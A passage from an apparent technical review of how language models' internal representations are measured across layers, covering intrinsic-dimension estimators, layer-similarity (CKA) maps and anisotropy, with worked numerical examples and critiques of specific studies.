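Both arguments concern the limit as distances shrink to zero, but an estimator works at the distances between the texts in its sample. If 10,000 points are scattered evenly on a strip of length 1 and width 0.000001, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.00005, or fifty times the width of the strip. Neighbours therefore differ almost entirely in their position along the length, and TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1.

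If a layer then multiplies the width by a million, the points fill a square, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.005, and TwoNN returns about 2. The estimate has doubled, although the true dimension was 2 throughout. The layer is Lipschitz with $L = 10^6$, so the theorem applies to it.

Both can be true because the term $\ln L$ in the last step of the proof becomes negligible only when $\rho$ is much smaller than $1/L$, which here means distances well below one millionth. Reaching such distances on the original strip would require well over a million points.

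Different measures can also disagree about the same strip. The values below are approximate and assume evenly scattered points.

| Width of the strip | TwoNN | GRIDE with $k = 32$ | Exponential of spectral entropy | True dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the middle row, a point's nearest neighbours are less than the strip's width away, but its 32nd and 64th neighbours are farther away than that. TwoNN and GRIDE therefore give different estimates of dimension for the same points.

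A stable estimate across scales does not solve the problem, because it is evidence only about the distances that the sample covers. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* tries values of $k$ from 1 to 4,096 and picks one where the estimate levels off. On the narrowest strip, GRIDE would return about 1 over nearly that whole range, which differs from the limiting dimension.

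*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes methods for keeping $L$ small during training, which limits how much a transformer can stretch its inputs. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time. Matching an ordinary baseline's 39.4% accuracy required a bound of $10^{264}$. The model may stretch real inputs far less than this upper bound allows. But with a bound this large, the guarantee is informative only at distances below $10^{-264}$, so it puts no practical limit on what an estimator can find among 10,000 texts.

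In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) stretched image data along one direction by brightening whole images of handwritten digits by random amounts. This lowered the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3. A small network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% correctly. Its estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell later, whereas the same network trained on the original images showed no early rise. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the early layers remove the variation in brightness, which carries no information about the digit, and so uncover the variation it had obscured.

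*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) described the conflict with theory before Schulte and Rügamer turned it into a theorem. The paper notes that dimension cannot rise for smooth continuous surfaces, and it explains the observed rises as the network undoing a stretch in its input along a dominant direction. In the paper's own experiments, on artificial data without a dominant direction, the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth.

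No published reply to Schulte and Rügamer seems to raise this objection, and Osman and colleagues cite their result without disputing it. The strip is therefore best taken as an illustration of what the theorem leaves open. It doesn't show that language models work this way.

A rising estimate can still reflect a real change in the data. At the distances between sampled texts, the points on the strip first vary in one way and then in two, and later layers receive them in that arrangement. The change is also more than a choice of units. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* considers changes of coordinates that leave a language model's output unchanged, and for models with the kind of normalisation used in Llama it allows any rotation. Rotations preserve all distances, whereas stretching one direction changes distances and would also change the length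 by which the next layer normalises the vector.

The strip example does not support the claim that the model has created new independent variables, since the second coordinate was there from the start. It also does not show that the amplified variation is useful, because stretching the strip would raise the estimate just as much if its width were rounding error. The height of an ID peak therefore does not measure how many variables a model uses, and a rising profile does not by itself mean that the model has analysed anything.

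Schulte and Rügamer propose that any future estimator should at least give estimates that never rise from layer to layer in a Lipschitz network. The strip example suggests that this is the wrong test for finite samples. To pass, an estimator would have to return 2 for the narrow strip, and it could hardly do so without also counting slight noise around a line as a dimension. *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Tempczyk et al., 2026) offers more practical tests. They apply transformations that change the dimension by a known amount, even when the starting dimension is unknown, and check whether the estimate changes accordingly. Leading estimators that are accurate on simple shapes fail some of these tests.

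### Neighbour distances and vector length

If the estimates do not track the limiting dimension, something else must make them rise. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts from WikiText through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and kept the last-token state at each layer. They applied GRIDE at six scales, from the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's up to the ratio of the 64th's to the 32nd's. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

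The distances grew through the hidden layers of all three models. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratio moved towards one, which raises the dimension estimate. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

It matters that the distances grow by similar amounts and not by the same factor. Suppose the 32nd neighbour lies at distance 10 and the 64th at distance 11. Using the shortcut $\ln 2/\ln\mu$:

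| Change to the two distances | New distances | Ratio | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 11 | 1.10 | 7.3 |
| Double both | 20 and 22 | 1.10 | 7.3 |
| Add 10 to both | 20 and 21 | 1.05 | 14.2 |

Schulte and Rügamer next looked for the cause of the growing distances. They ruled out the number of coordinates, which stays at 4,096 in every layer, and the average cosine similarity between texts, which changes little before the last layer. But the vectors' average length grew across the hidden layers in much the same pattern as the distances. They propose that a model moves the last token's state into a different region for each prompt to tell the contexts apart, and that this expansion increases the distances, which in turn shape the ID profile. They leave the final layer out of the main comparison because a last normalisation step changes it drastically, lengthening the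 vectors in Llama and Mistral and shortening them in Pythia.

Vector length is a weaker explanation of the profile than this suggests. If every vector became twice as long, all the distances would double and the estimate would stay the same, as in the second row of the table. The lengths also keep growing through layers where the estimates are falling. In the image classifiers that Schulte and Rügamer studied, the vectors tend to become shorter with depth, yet the estimates still rise in the early layers. Length can explain why texts move apart, but the rise and fall of the profile depends on how the expansion changes the ratios between distances.

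The change in the ratios is also compatible with a rise in dimension, because it is how a higher dimension at the scale of the sample shows up in the data. When a layer adds many new and independent sources of variation to a cloud of points, it adds roughly the same amount to the squared distance between any two of them. Near and far neighbours end up at similar distances, and the estimate goes up. The measurements show how the estimator arrives at its number, but not whether the added variation is context, meaning or something else.

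### Does spectral entropy explain the peak?

An expansion can be equal in all directions or concentrated in a few. To find out which, Schulte and Rügamer computed the spectral entropy of the same last-token states after subtracting their mean. In all three language models, it rose strongly in the early layers and fell in later ones, much like the GRIDE estimates. The two curves also resembled each other in vision transformers and image classifiers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that an ID profile is better understood as a measure of how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions. Unlike dimension, entropy can rise from layer to layer without contradicting any theorem.

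The resemblance is a good reason to report both measures, but it is only modest evidence that they measure the same thing. Schulte and Rügamer compare the curves by eye and give no correlation coefficient. Even a high coefficient would be hard to interpret, because neighbouring layers have similar values and any two smooth curves with a hump in the middle will correlate. They also give no derivation linking the two quantities. Earlier theory connects intrinsic dimension with a different entropy, defined on the curved surface where the data lie.

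The strip shows one way the match could arise. A layer that widens it from 0.000001 to 1 makes two linear directions equally strong, which raises both the TwoNN estimate and the exponential of spectral entropy from 1 to 2. If the early layers of a language model mostly even out the strength of directions this way, the two profiles should rise together. But at a width of 0.001, the TwoNN estimate is already close to 2 while the entropy has hardly changed, so the TwoNN estimate can rise well before the entropy does.

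Ansuini and colleagues have stronger evidence that a linear measure can miss what TwoNN detects. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, they needed about 200 linear directions to account for 90% of the variance, but TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. They then generated Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations as the real data. The two datasets have almost the same spectral entropy, because entropy depends only on the variances along the principal directions. But the TwoNN estimate was about a hundred times higher for the Gaussian data than for the real data, and it kept rising as they added points. The distribution of variance alone therefore does not determine the TwoNN estimate.

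Across the layers of VGG-16, the number of linear directions followed a similar curve whether the network was trained or had random weights, but the TwoNN profile was nearly flat with random weights and had a clear hump after training. If the TwoNN estimates merely reflected linear spread, the untrained network's TwoNN profile should have had a hump too.

These results come from image classifiers, and the number of directions needed for 90% of the variance differs from spectral entropy. Schulte and Rügamer found matching entropy and ID curves in image classifiers too, including VGG-16. So the two measures could rise and fall in the same layers of a trained network, even though point clouds with the same entropy can have very different TwoNN estimates. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* likewise stresses that manifold dimension and effective rank need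 not agree.

The Gaussian comparison would be a good way to settle the question for language. A researcher could build a Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations as the real representations at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then run GRIDE on it. If the Gaussian profile had a peak that started and ended at the same layers as the real one, linear spread would be enough to explain the profile's shape. If the Gaussian profile were flat or peaked elsewhere, the real peak would have to come from the finer arrangement of neighbours, which spectral entropy cannot detect.

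The estimates can be informative even if they do not measure dimension. Across 14 image classifiers, Ansuini and colleagues found that networks with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between the estimate and the error rate. When they trained a small network on randomly assigned labels, so that it could only memorise, the estimates rose in the second half of the network instead of falling. A theorem about vanishing distances does not account for these results, though it does make "dimension" in the strict sense a poor name for what the estimates measure.

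### How repeated final words change the estimate

Repeated final words cause a more practical problem, which Osman and colleagues described in August 2026. They used eleven sets of 10,000 passages, each with between 1 and 10,000 different final nouns. The estimates hardly varied between the four separate samples they drew for each set.

The number of passages that end in each noun predicts the neighbour rank at which the estimate changes its meaning. Here, as in Osman and colleagues, $k$ is the rank of the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares, so $k = 128$ means the 64th and the 128th. Cheng and colleagues use $k$ for the nearer one. If $N$ passages end equally often in $n$ different nouns, each noun has $m = N/n$ passages. Each passage then has $m - 1$ others close to it that end in the same noun. While $k$ is smaller than $m$, both neighbours can end in the same noun as the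 passage. Once $k$ reaches $m$, the farther neighbour must end in a different noun, and once $k/2$ reaches $m$, both must.

The switch therefore begins when

$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

With 10,000 passages and $k = 128$, the switch begins at about 78 nouns and is complete at twice that number, about 156. Below 78, the estimate reflects variation within single nouns, and above 156 it reflects differences between nouns.

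The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it fits the data well. Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates from six scales, with $k$ between 16 and 512, against the ratio $k/m$. At the four layers of Qwen3-8B that they show, the six curves nearly coincided and rose as the ratio passed 1. The last layer was noisier. They also found the switch at the predicted place in seven other models, with a maximum-likelihood estimator instead of GRIDE, and with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words.

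Adding nouns lowers the estimate on the side of the switch with few nouns and raises it on the side with many. Osman and colleagues conjecture that the estimate falls because each noun then has fewer passages, which sample the variation in its context less fully. The rise gets smaller as more nouns are added. At $k = 512$, at least 99.4% of a passage's neighbours must end in another noun when there are 2,500 nouns, and at least 99.8% when there are 5,000, so the two profiles are almost the same.

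The switch also explains the reversed ordering of nouns and prepositions. Both comparisons used 10,000 passages of each kind at $k = 128$:

| Sample | Different nouns | Passages per noun | Different prepositions | Passages per preposition | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in natural text | Over 2,600 | About 4 | About 43 | About 230 | Nouns |
| Matched | 25 | 400 | 25 | 400 | Prepositions |

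In natural text, an average noun appears in far fewer than 128 passages and an average preposition in more. The first comparison therefore compares how different nouns are arranged with how single prepositions vary with context. The matched comparison measures variation with context for both. Osman and colleagues point out that a 2026 study by Lucia Domenichelli and colleagues also found higher dimension for word classes with large vocabularies, but did not control for this difference in passages per word.

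### What this means for profiles from natural text

Cutting texts at arbitrary points makes some final words far more common than others. In English, "the" makes up roughly one word in twenty, so it would end about 500 of 10,000 texts, while thousands of rarer words would end one or two each. Cheng and colleagues typically used the 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours. Both can share a text's final word only if that word ends at least 65 texts, and neither can if it ends 32 or fewer. A single sample of natural text thus mixes distances between texts that share a final word with distances between texts that don't.

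The estimator then returns a blend. For TwoNN, where the average of $\ln\mu$ is $1/d$, the blend is a harmonic mean. Suppose half the texts have a local dimension of 8, because their neighbours share their final word, and the other half have a dimension of 16. The combined estimate is

$$\frac{1}{0.5/8 + 0.5/16} \approx 10.7$$

If three quarters of the texts belonged to the first group, it would be 9.1. The height of a profile can therefore differ between two corpora just because one has more repeated final words, even if the model treats each word the same way. A difference in peak height between novels and Wikipedia, or between two models that tokenize words differently, is hard to interpret without a count of the final tokens.

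The choice of scale also changes the mixture. Cheng and colleagues used the 64th neighbour for ordinary novels in Llama-3-8B, but the 256th for the same novels with shuffled tokens. A word must therefore end more than 2.5% of the shuffled texts to supply both neighbours, compared with about 0.6% of the ordinary ones. The estimate for shuffled text should then depend more on differences between words, and in Osman and colleagues' data, estimates that depend more on these differences are higher. If the same holds for shuffled text, the different scales would have narrowed the gap between ordinary and shuffled text, so they could not have produced it.

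The shape of the profile is much more reliable than its height. The central peak that Osman and colleagues found at every scale was present even when all 10,000 passages ended in the same noun, so variation in the final word cannot have caused it there. Doimo and colleagues also found a peak near the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with multiple-choice prompts, which normally all end in the same token. If two profiles rise and fall together, a blend of them will too, as long as its proportions stay the same from layer to layer.

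That condition probably fails in the late layers, where the looser clustering that causes Osman and colleagues' false second peak moves some texts from the lower kind of estimate to the higher one. In natural text, where only some words are close to switching between the two, this could make the fall after the main peak look shallower than it is or shift its steepest point. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, either effect could move both edges of the peak. A middle peak is therefore well supported, but its reported edges could depend partly on how often the final words repeat.

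## Whether similarity between layers shows a boundary at the same depth

If a model switches to a new kind of representation at some depth, layers on the same side of the switch should resemble one another more than they resemble layers on the other side. A measure of similarity between layers could then locate the switch without estimating dimension. This second estimate of its depth would be useful because the edges of the dimension peak depend on the rule used to locate them, and perhaps on how often texts end in the same word.

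### How to read a similarity map

Researchers usually compute CKA for every pair of layers and display the scores as a square map, with the layers in order along both sides. The diagonal compares each layer with itself, so its scores are always 1. A block is a square of high scores on the diagonal, where all the layers in a range resemble one another. If the block has a sharp edge, the scores drop within a layer or two, at the same depth in every row. If the scores instead fall steadily with distance from the diagonal, any dividing line is arbitrary.

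Neighbouring layers should score highly in any case, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives. Suppose that each update is unrelated to what was there before, and that hidden states and updates spread evenly over the same directions. Layer $b$ then still contains everything that was in an earlier layer $a$. With many texts, the numerator of linear CKA is proportional to $V_a^2$ and the denominator to $V_aV_b$, where $V$ is the total variance at a layer, so

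$$\text{CKA}(a,b) = \frac{V_a}{V_b}$$

If the variance starts at 1 and every layer adds 0.1, the similarity between neighbouring layers is always at least 0.91, even though each update is new. The table compares this case with one in which layer 17 adds 3 and every other layer adds 0.01.

| Similarity of layer 12 to | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal updates (smooth gradient) | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
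| One large update at layer 17 (sharp edge) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With equal updates, layers 0 and 4 have a similarity of 0.71, while layers 28 and 32 have a similarity of 0.90. A bright area among the late layers can therefore arise simply because the running total is large compared with each new update.

An edge at the bottom of a map can also be an artefact. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), a paper on choosing which layers to retrain, found near-zero similarity between the input and output of RoBERTa's first layer. It measured this on a special token whose input vector is the same in every text, so subtracting the average leaves only zeros at the input. Last-token maps have the same problem if all the prompts end in the same word.

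### The break in OPT-1.3B

The main evidence for a boundary near the dimension peak comes from Cheng and Antonello, who computed linear CKA between the layers of OPT-1.3B. They described at least two phases, with a break roughly where the estimated dimension is highest. They judged this from a map of the CKA scores and gave no rule for locating the break. They did not say which texts or tokens they used for the map, or whether they debiased the scores. For their dimension estimates, they used the last tokens of 10,000 twenty-word passages from the Pile.

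They place the transition at layer 17 of 24, where the model's next-word predictions start to improve sharply. To measure this, they trained a linear transformation from each layer's representations to the last layer's and tested the resulting predictions on 2,000 texts. They report that the similarity maps of OPT-125M, OPT-13B and Pythia-6.9B generally agree with the first model's, although predictions improve more gradually in Pythia.

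A break at the maximum does not fit the abstraction phase as Cheng and colleagues define it, because their phase spans the whole peak in intrinsic dimension and the break would split it in two. Cheng and Antonello instead propose that the model builds up abstract information until the maximum and then turns to prediction. On that account, the break marks the end of abstraction. The change from representing wording to representing meaning should come earlier, where the peak begins, and they report no break there.

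### Blocks in other language models

Training for a task can also produce blocks. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, studied older models that read text in both directions. Before task training, ALBERT's CKA map was a smooth gradient. After training on whether one sentence follows from another, it had two blocks, covering roughly the first 10 and the last 14 layers. RoBERTa's blocks were often sharper, while ELECTRA mostly had none. The maps used the classification token on each task's validation examples, and the researchers identified the blocks by eye.

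They then tested what the late block did by skipping RoBERTa's last four layers and feeding the output of an earlier layer into the classifier. On Yelp reviews, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%. The late layers were similar because the representation already contained the answer. A sharp edge in similarity can therefore mark the depth where a task's answer comes to dominate the representation.

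In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) report three blocks of layers, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialization. They studied GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, using all the tokens of 2,000 Wikipedia sequences. They took the hidden states after normalisation but before the residual addition. Their CKA compares these states with an RBF kernel, a score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two states move apart, instead of the dot products used in linear CKA. This is unusual, since *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the linear version as almost universal.

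Fu and colleagues say that CKA can identify the phases automatically, but they give no procedure or boundary layers and do not name the model whose map they show, so their blocks cannot be compared with a dimension peak. The label "compression" is also doubtful. It comes from a different calculation, in which they estimated the linear transformation between successive layers and counted its strong directions. In GPT-2 the count fell from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then rose steadily to 756 at layer 11, so only one edge was sharp. They found the middle block with the RBF kernel, but when they repeated the calculation with an approximation of that kernel, the count stayed high in all layers, so it showed no compression in that block.

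More precise boundaries come from Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*. At each layer, they link every token in a prompt to the earlier token with the closest hidden state. Two layers are similar if they have many links in common. The researchers then use spectral clustering, a method that divides the layers into a chosen number of groups so that similar layers stay together. For one five-example exam prompt from MMLU and three groups, the results were:

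| Model | Early group | Middle group | Late group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–3 | 4–17 | 18–32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–7 | 8–20 | 21–28 |

Layer 0 is the input before any processing. Sakajo and colleagues consider these groups of layers consistent with the phases in Cheng and colleagues' dimension profile. In Llama-3-8B, the peak in that profile runs from about layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20. The middle group has a similar width but starts and ends two or three layers earlier. The comparison is loose because it involves two versions of Llama and very different texts.

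The late border matches a change in intrinsic dimension more closely. Doimo and colleagues, who also used five-example MMLU prompts, found that their dimension estimates for Llama-3-8B fell sharply just after layer 16. Using the logit lens, Sakajo and colleagues found that Llama started to predict one of the answer letters at layer 18, exactly at the late border, and Qwen at layer 22, one layer after its border. On these prompts, the late border seems to mark where the model starts to move towards its answer.

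The links give some idea of what changes at the early border. In a prompt with news articles, the first layers of Llama linked repeated mentions of "Philadelphia", while layers 4 to 16 linked consecutive words of the instructions. This looks like a move from single words to phrases. However, layers 18 to 32 linked repeated mentions of "police", so links between matching words returned. These are selected examples, and they show more about how tokens in one text relate than about whether texts with similar meanings lie close together.

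### Are the borders sharper than a gradient?

Clustering follows a stated rule, so it is better than judging a map by eye. But if the number of groups is set to three, clustering will produce three groups even from a smooth gradient. Sakajo and colleagues check how sharp the borders are with conductance, the share of a group's total similarity that lies with layers outside it. Lower values mean sharper borders. With three groups on MMLU, average conductance was 0.57 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen when they compared links, and 0.64 and 0.81 when they used CKA.

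These values do not rule out a gradient. If similarity falls linearly from 1 for identical layers to 0 for the most distant pair, the map has no boundary, yet dividing it into three equal groups gives an average conductance of 0.55. The reported borders are no sharper than that, although the comparison is approximate because group sizes and the scaling of the scores differ.

The groups were stable across prompts. With three groups, the adjusted Rand index between the link-based groupings of different MMLU prompts averaged 0.91 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen. This is good evidence that the groups aren't random, but weaker evidence of a boundary, because a clustering method would also split a gradual change in about the same place each time. CKA groupings were less stable on Chinese exam questions, where the index was 0.67 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen.

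*DOCS* (2025) compares layers by the weight matrices that determine what attention copies between tokens, so its results do not depend on any prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, one group of similar layers is centred near layer 10 and a less distinct one starts after layer 21. In Gemma-2-9B, the first group is centred near layer 19 and the second starts after layer 27. The groups are visible on maps of the similarity between layers and in averages over small squares along the diagonal, but *DOCS* gives no exact borders for the first group. The larger Llama-3.1-70B has several groups, so the number of phases is not the same in every model.

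| Study | Model | Texts and tokens | Similarity measure | Boundary | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Antonello | OPT-1.3B | Not stated for the map | Linear CKA | Near the dimension maximum | By eye |
| Fu and colleagues | Not named for the map | All tokens of Wikipedia sequences | RBF CKA | No layers given | No rule given |
| Sakajo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | All tokens of one exam prompt | Shared links | After layers 3 and 17 | Clustering into three groups |
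| Sakajo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | All tokens of one exam prompt | Shared links | After layers 7 and 20 | Clustering into three groups |
| *DOCS* | Llama-3.1-8B | None | Similarity of weights | Late group after layer 21 | Maps and local averages |
| Phang and colleagues | ALBERT after task training | Classification token | CKA | After about layer 10 of 24 | By eye |

### Could one direction produce the blocks?

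Nguyen and colleagues traced the blocks of similar layers in image classifiers to a few dominant images whose activations lined up along one direction. When each of two layers has a single direction that accounts for nearly all its variance, CKA is approximately the squared cosine between the inputs' positions along that direction in one layer and their positions in the other.

Removing the first principal component before computing CKA made the blocks much weaker. Penalizing layers during training when that component held more than 20% of their variance eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy. The blocks also differed between training runs, because each network had its own set of dominant images. If the blocks were stages that the task required, we would expect them to match better across runs.

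Some language models have directions this strong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines the effect of unusually large activations, measures the share of variance on the first principal component with and without the first token of each text:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |

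Leaving out the first token removes the direction's dominance almost completely in GPT-2, but the direction stays nearly as strong in the Pythia models. If two layers of Pythia-160M each had 88.2% of their variance on the same direction, with the texts in the same positions along it, their CKA would be at least 0.98 even if they had nothing else in common. We could therefore learn very little about the rest of the hidden state from a bright block in such a model.

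If Cheng and Antonello used last tokens for their maps, as they did for dimension, the maps leave out the first token, so it cannot explain the break. A direction that stays strong in later tokens, as in Pythia, still could. There is no corresponding figure for OPT-1.3B, so we do not know how much this matters for their main result.

Newer models may have the same weakness. *LastOPD* (2026), a paper on training one model to imitate another, averaged the size of each coordinate over all layers and tokens in five models. The largest average was 32 to 83 times the median. This is a good reason to check whether the largest coordinate also has a large variance, which a large average does not by itself imply.

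### What debiasing can and cannot fix

Debiasing corrects for small samples, but whether it also corrects for outliers depends on how many there are. Suppose a prompt has 999 ordinary tokens, whose hidden states vary equally in 100 directions, and one token whose vector is 100 times as long in both of the layers being compared. Apart from that token, the two layers are unrelated. Plain CKA still gives them a score above 0.99, because the product of the long vector with itself outweighs all the other products.

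Debiased CKA leaves out the product of each token with itself, so the score falls to around zero. But if two tokens have very long vectors that point the same way, the product between them remains and the score returns to nearly 1. This would happen if a researcher pooled the tokens of many prompts and each prompt had its own extreme first token. For the same reason, debiasing did not remove the effect of dominant images from the maps of Nguyen and colleagues, which used batches that could contain several such images.

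Sakajo and colleagues also used debiased CKA, but within single prompts, where one extreme first token would distort the result less. Fu and colleagues' kernel limits the effect of outliers by giving two hidden states that are far apart a score near zero, however long their vectors are. Nguyen and colleagues found weaker blocks with this kernel than with the linear one, but removing the dominant images still eliminated the blocks.

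Cheng and Antonello, Fu and colleagues, and Sakajo and colleagues do not report similarity maps with the dominant direction removed or the first token left out. So it is unknown whether the blocks in language models would also disappear under the tests that removed them in image classifiers. The image classifiers were also large networks trained on small datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues say that language models need separate study.

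### Changes that CKA can miss

CKA can also miss a real boundary. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, weakest first, and checked when each measure showed a change larger than the normal difference between networks trained from different starting values. CKA did so only after 97% of the components were deleted, when a probe's accuracy had already fallen from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). Another measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, did so at about 85%, when accuracy was still 70%. A layer could therefore gain or lose a lot of linguistic information without an edge appearing on a CKA map.

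Sakajo and colleagues' experiments with removing layers support the same conclusion. For each similarity measure, they removed the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that changed the hidden states least by that measure. Cosine similarity selected layers 24 to 27, and CKA selected layers 24, 25, 26 and 31. Removing the first set reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 70.4% to 43.0%, while removing the second reduced it to 5.8%. Layer 31 evidently made an important change to the hidden states that CKA barely detected. CKA ignores rotations, so one possible explanation is that the layer moved information into the directions that the output matrix uses.

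Cosine similarity is no more reliable in general. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that earlier layer comparisons using it were extremely sensitive to a few "rogue" coordinates.

### Measures based on neighbours

Measures that use only the order of distances are less affected by outliers. If one token is already far from all the others, moving it ten times farther away does not change any other token's nearest neighbour. Sakajo and colleagues' links are also less affected, because each token contributes one link however long its vector is. The same is true of information imbalance, so its dip in forward scope at the dimension peak is less likely to be caused by a few extreme texts.

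But a strong direction can still affect which texts are neighbours if ordinary tokens vary along it. In the Pythia models, one direction holds around 90% of the variance even without the first token, so two texts can hardly be close unless they have similar positions along that direction. Using ranks therefore solves the problem better in models like GPT-2 than in models like Pythia.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares a wide range of recent models. It finds that the arrangement of inputs changes with depth and that layers at corresponding depths in different models resemble each other. A statistical test confirms this diagonal pattern. Sakajo and colleagues see groups like their own in the paper's neighbour-based maps, but the diagonal pattern would also appear if all models changed gradually at a similar pace, so it is better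 evidence for a common order of processing than for a common boundary.

A fairer test would use the same last-token states for the dimension profile and the similarity map. It would remove the dominant direction, then check whether similarity between neighbouring layers drops more at any depth than it would if updates accumulated smoothly. In Llama-3-8B, an abstraction phase should produce such a drop near layer 6 or 7.

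### Does similarity add a second date?

CKA is a global measure and GRIDE a local one, so they need not show a boundary at the same depth. But both are computed from the same hidden states, so a single change in those states can affect both. When a layer adds many new directions of variation, the dimension estimate tends to rise and similarity to earlier layers falls. In the late layers, texts that share a final word cluster less tightly, which can shift the dimension estimate and lower CKA. If both measures showed a boundary at the same depth, the case that the geometry changes there would be stronger, but their agreement would not be independent evidence about the cause.

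The evidence is better for a late boundary than for an early one. Cheng and Antonello's break lies at a relative depth of about 0.7. Sakajo and colleagues' late groups start at 0.56 in Llama and 0.75 in Qwen, and the late group in Llama's weights starts after 0.66. These depths are too far apart to count as the same depth, but in OPT, Llama and Qwen the change in similarity is close to the depth where predictions take shape. For the start of the peak, where the model supposedly moves from wording to meaning, the only boundaries with stated layers are Sakajo and colleagues' early ones, and their method would have produced an early boundary whether or not the model had one. Similarity therefore adds some support for a turn towards output, but it does not yet provide a second estimate of the depth where an abstraction phase starts.

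## Whether anisotropy agrees with the dimension profile

In the best-known curve for modern language models, anisotropy is highest in the layers where dimension peaks. We might expect it to be low there if the peak reflects the hidden states really spreading out. Other studies have found that anisotropy rises towards the output, stays flat with depth, or is lowest in the middle layers.

### Cosine similarity and a few outlying coordinates

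Early work measured anisotropy by the average cosine similarity between unrelated words. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, sampled about 1,000 word representations at each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer, where any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. Higher layers were generally more anisotropic in all three models, though BERT's next-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. The input layers, which contain no context, were nearly always less anisotropic than the later ones. Ethayarajh therefore suggested that anisotropy is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it.

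*All Bark and No Bite* traced the high average cosine in GPT-2 to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so the average can be divided among them. In GPT-2's last layer the average was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of it. These three also largely determined which words were measured as similar, since cosines computed without them explained only 23% of the variation in the original cosines. Yet setting them to zero hardly changed GPT-2's predictions.

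In the last layers of several models, cosine similarity matched people's judgements of word similarity poorly, so those layers seemed to have lost word meaning. After *All Bark and No Bite* rescaled every coordinate to the same mean and spread, similarity in the late layers matched those judgements about as well as in the middle layers, and sometimes better, so the apparent loss came from computing cosine similarity without rescaling.

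Even in GPT-2, whether anisotropy rises with depth depends on the measure. *IsoScore* (2021) introduced a score from 0, when the variance lies along very few directions, to 1, when it is spread evenly across all of them. The score did not fall significantly between GPT-2's earlier and later layers. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) used a different measure and found that isotropy fell steadily in the upper layers.

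### The bell-shaped curve

Razzhigaev and colleagues compared encoders, which read a text in both directions, with decoders, which read from left to right and predict the next token. Their main measure was the share of variance along the direction of greatest variance, after subtracting the average vector. They ran Wikipedia text through the models, grouped the token vectors at each layer into batches of at least 4,096, and averaged the results over batches.

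In the decoders, which included GPT-2, OPT, Llama-2 and Falcon, anisotropy followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the middle layers. In BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, it stayed fairly level. In two decoders, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, anisotropy grew during training and then stabilised.

This seems to contradict the last-token results. Cheng and colleagues' dimension peak covers much of the same range of layers, and Schulte and Rügamer found that the spectral entropy of last-token states also rises in early layers and falls later. Variance would then be both most concentrated and most evenly spread in roughly the same layers.

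Schulte and Rügamer's cosine similarities match neither pattern. The average cosine between the last tokens of different prompts was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. It varied little with depth until the last layer, where it dropped, probably because of the final normalisation step. The drop was clearest in Pythia.

### How much the choice of formula explains

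Part of the disagreement comes from the formula used to measure anisotropy. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, while variance depends on squared length, so a few very long vectors can dominate the variance but barely affect the average cosine. In GPT-2, which appears in both sets of studies, the average cosine is highest in the last layer, but the variance share is highest in the middle layers.

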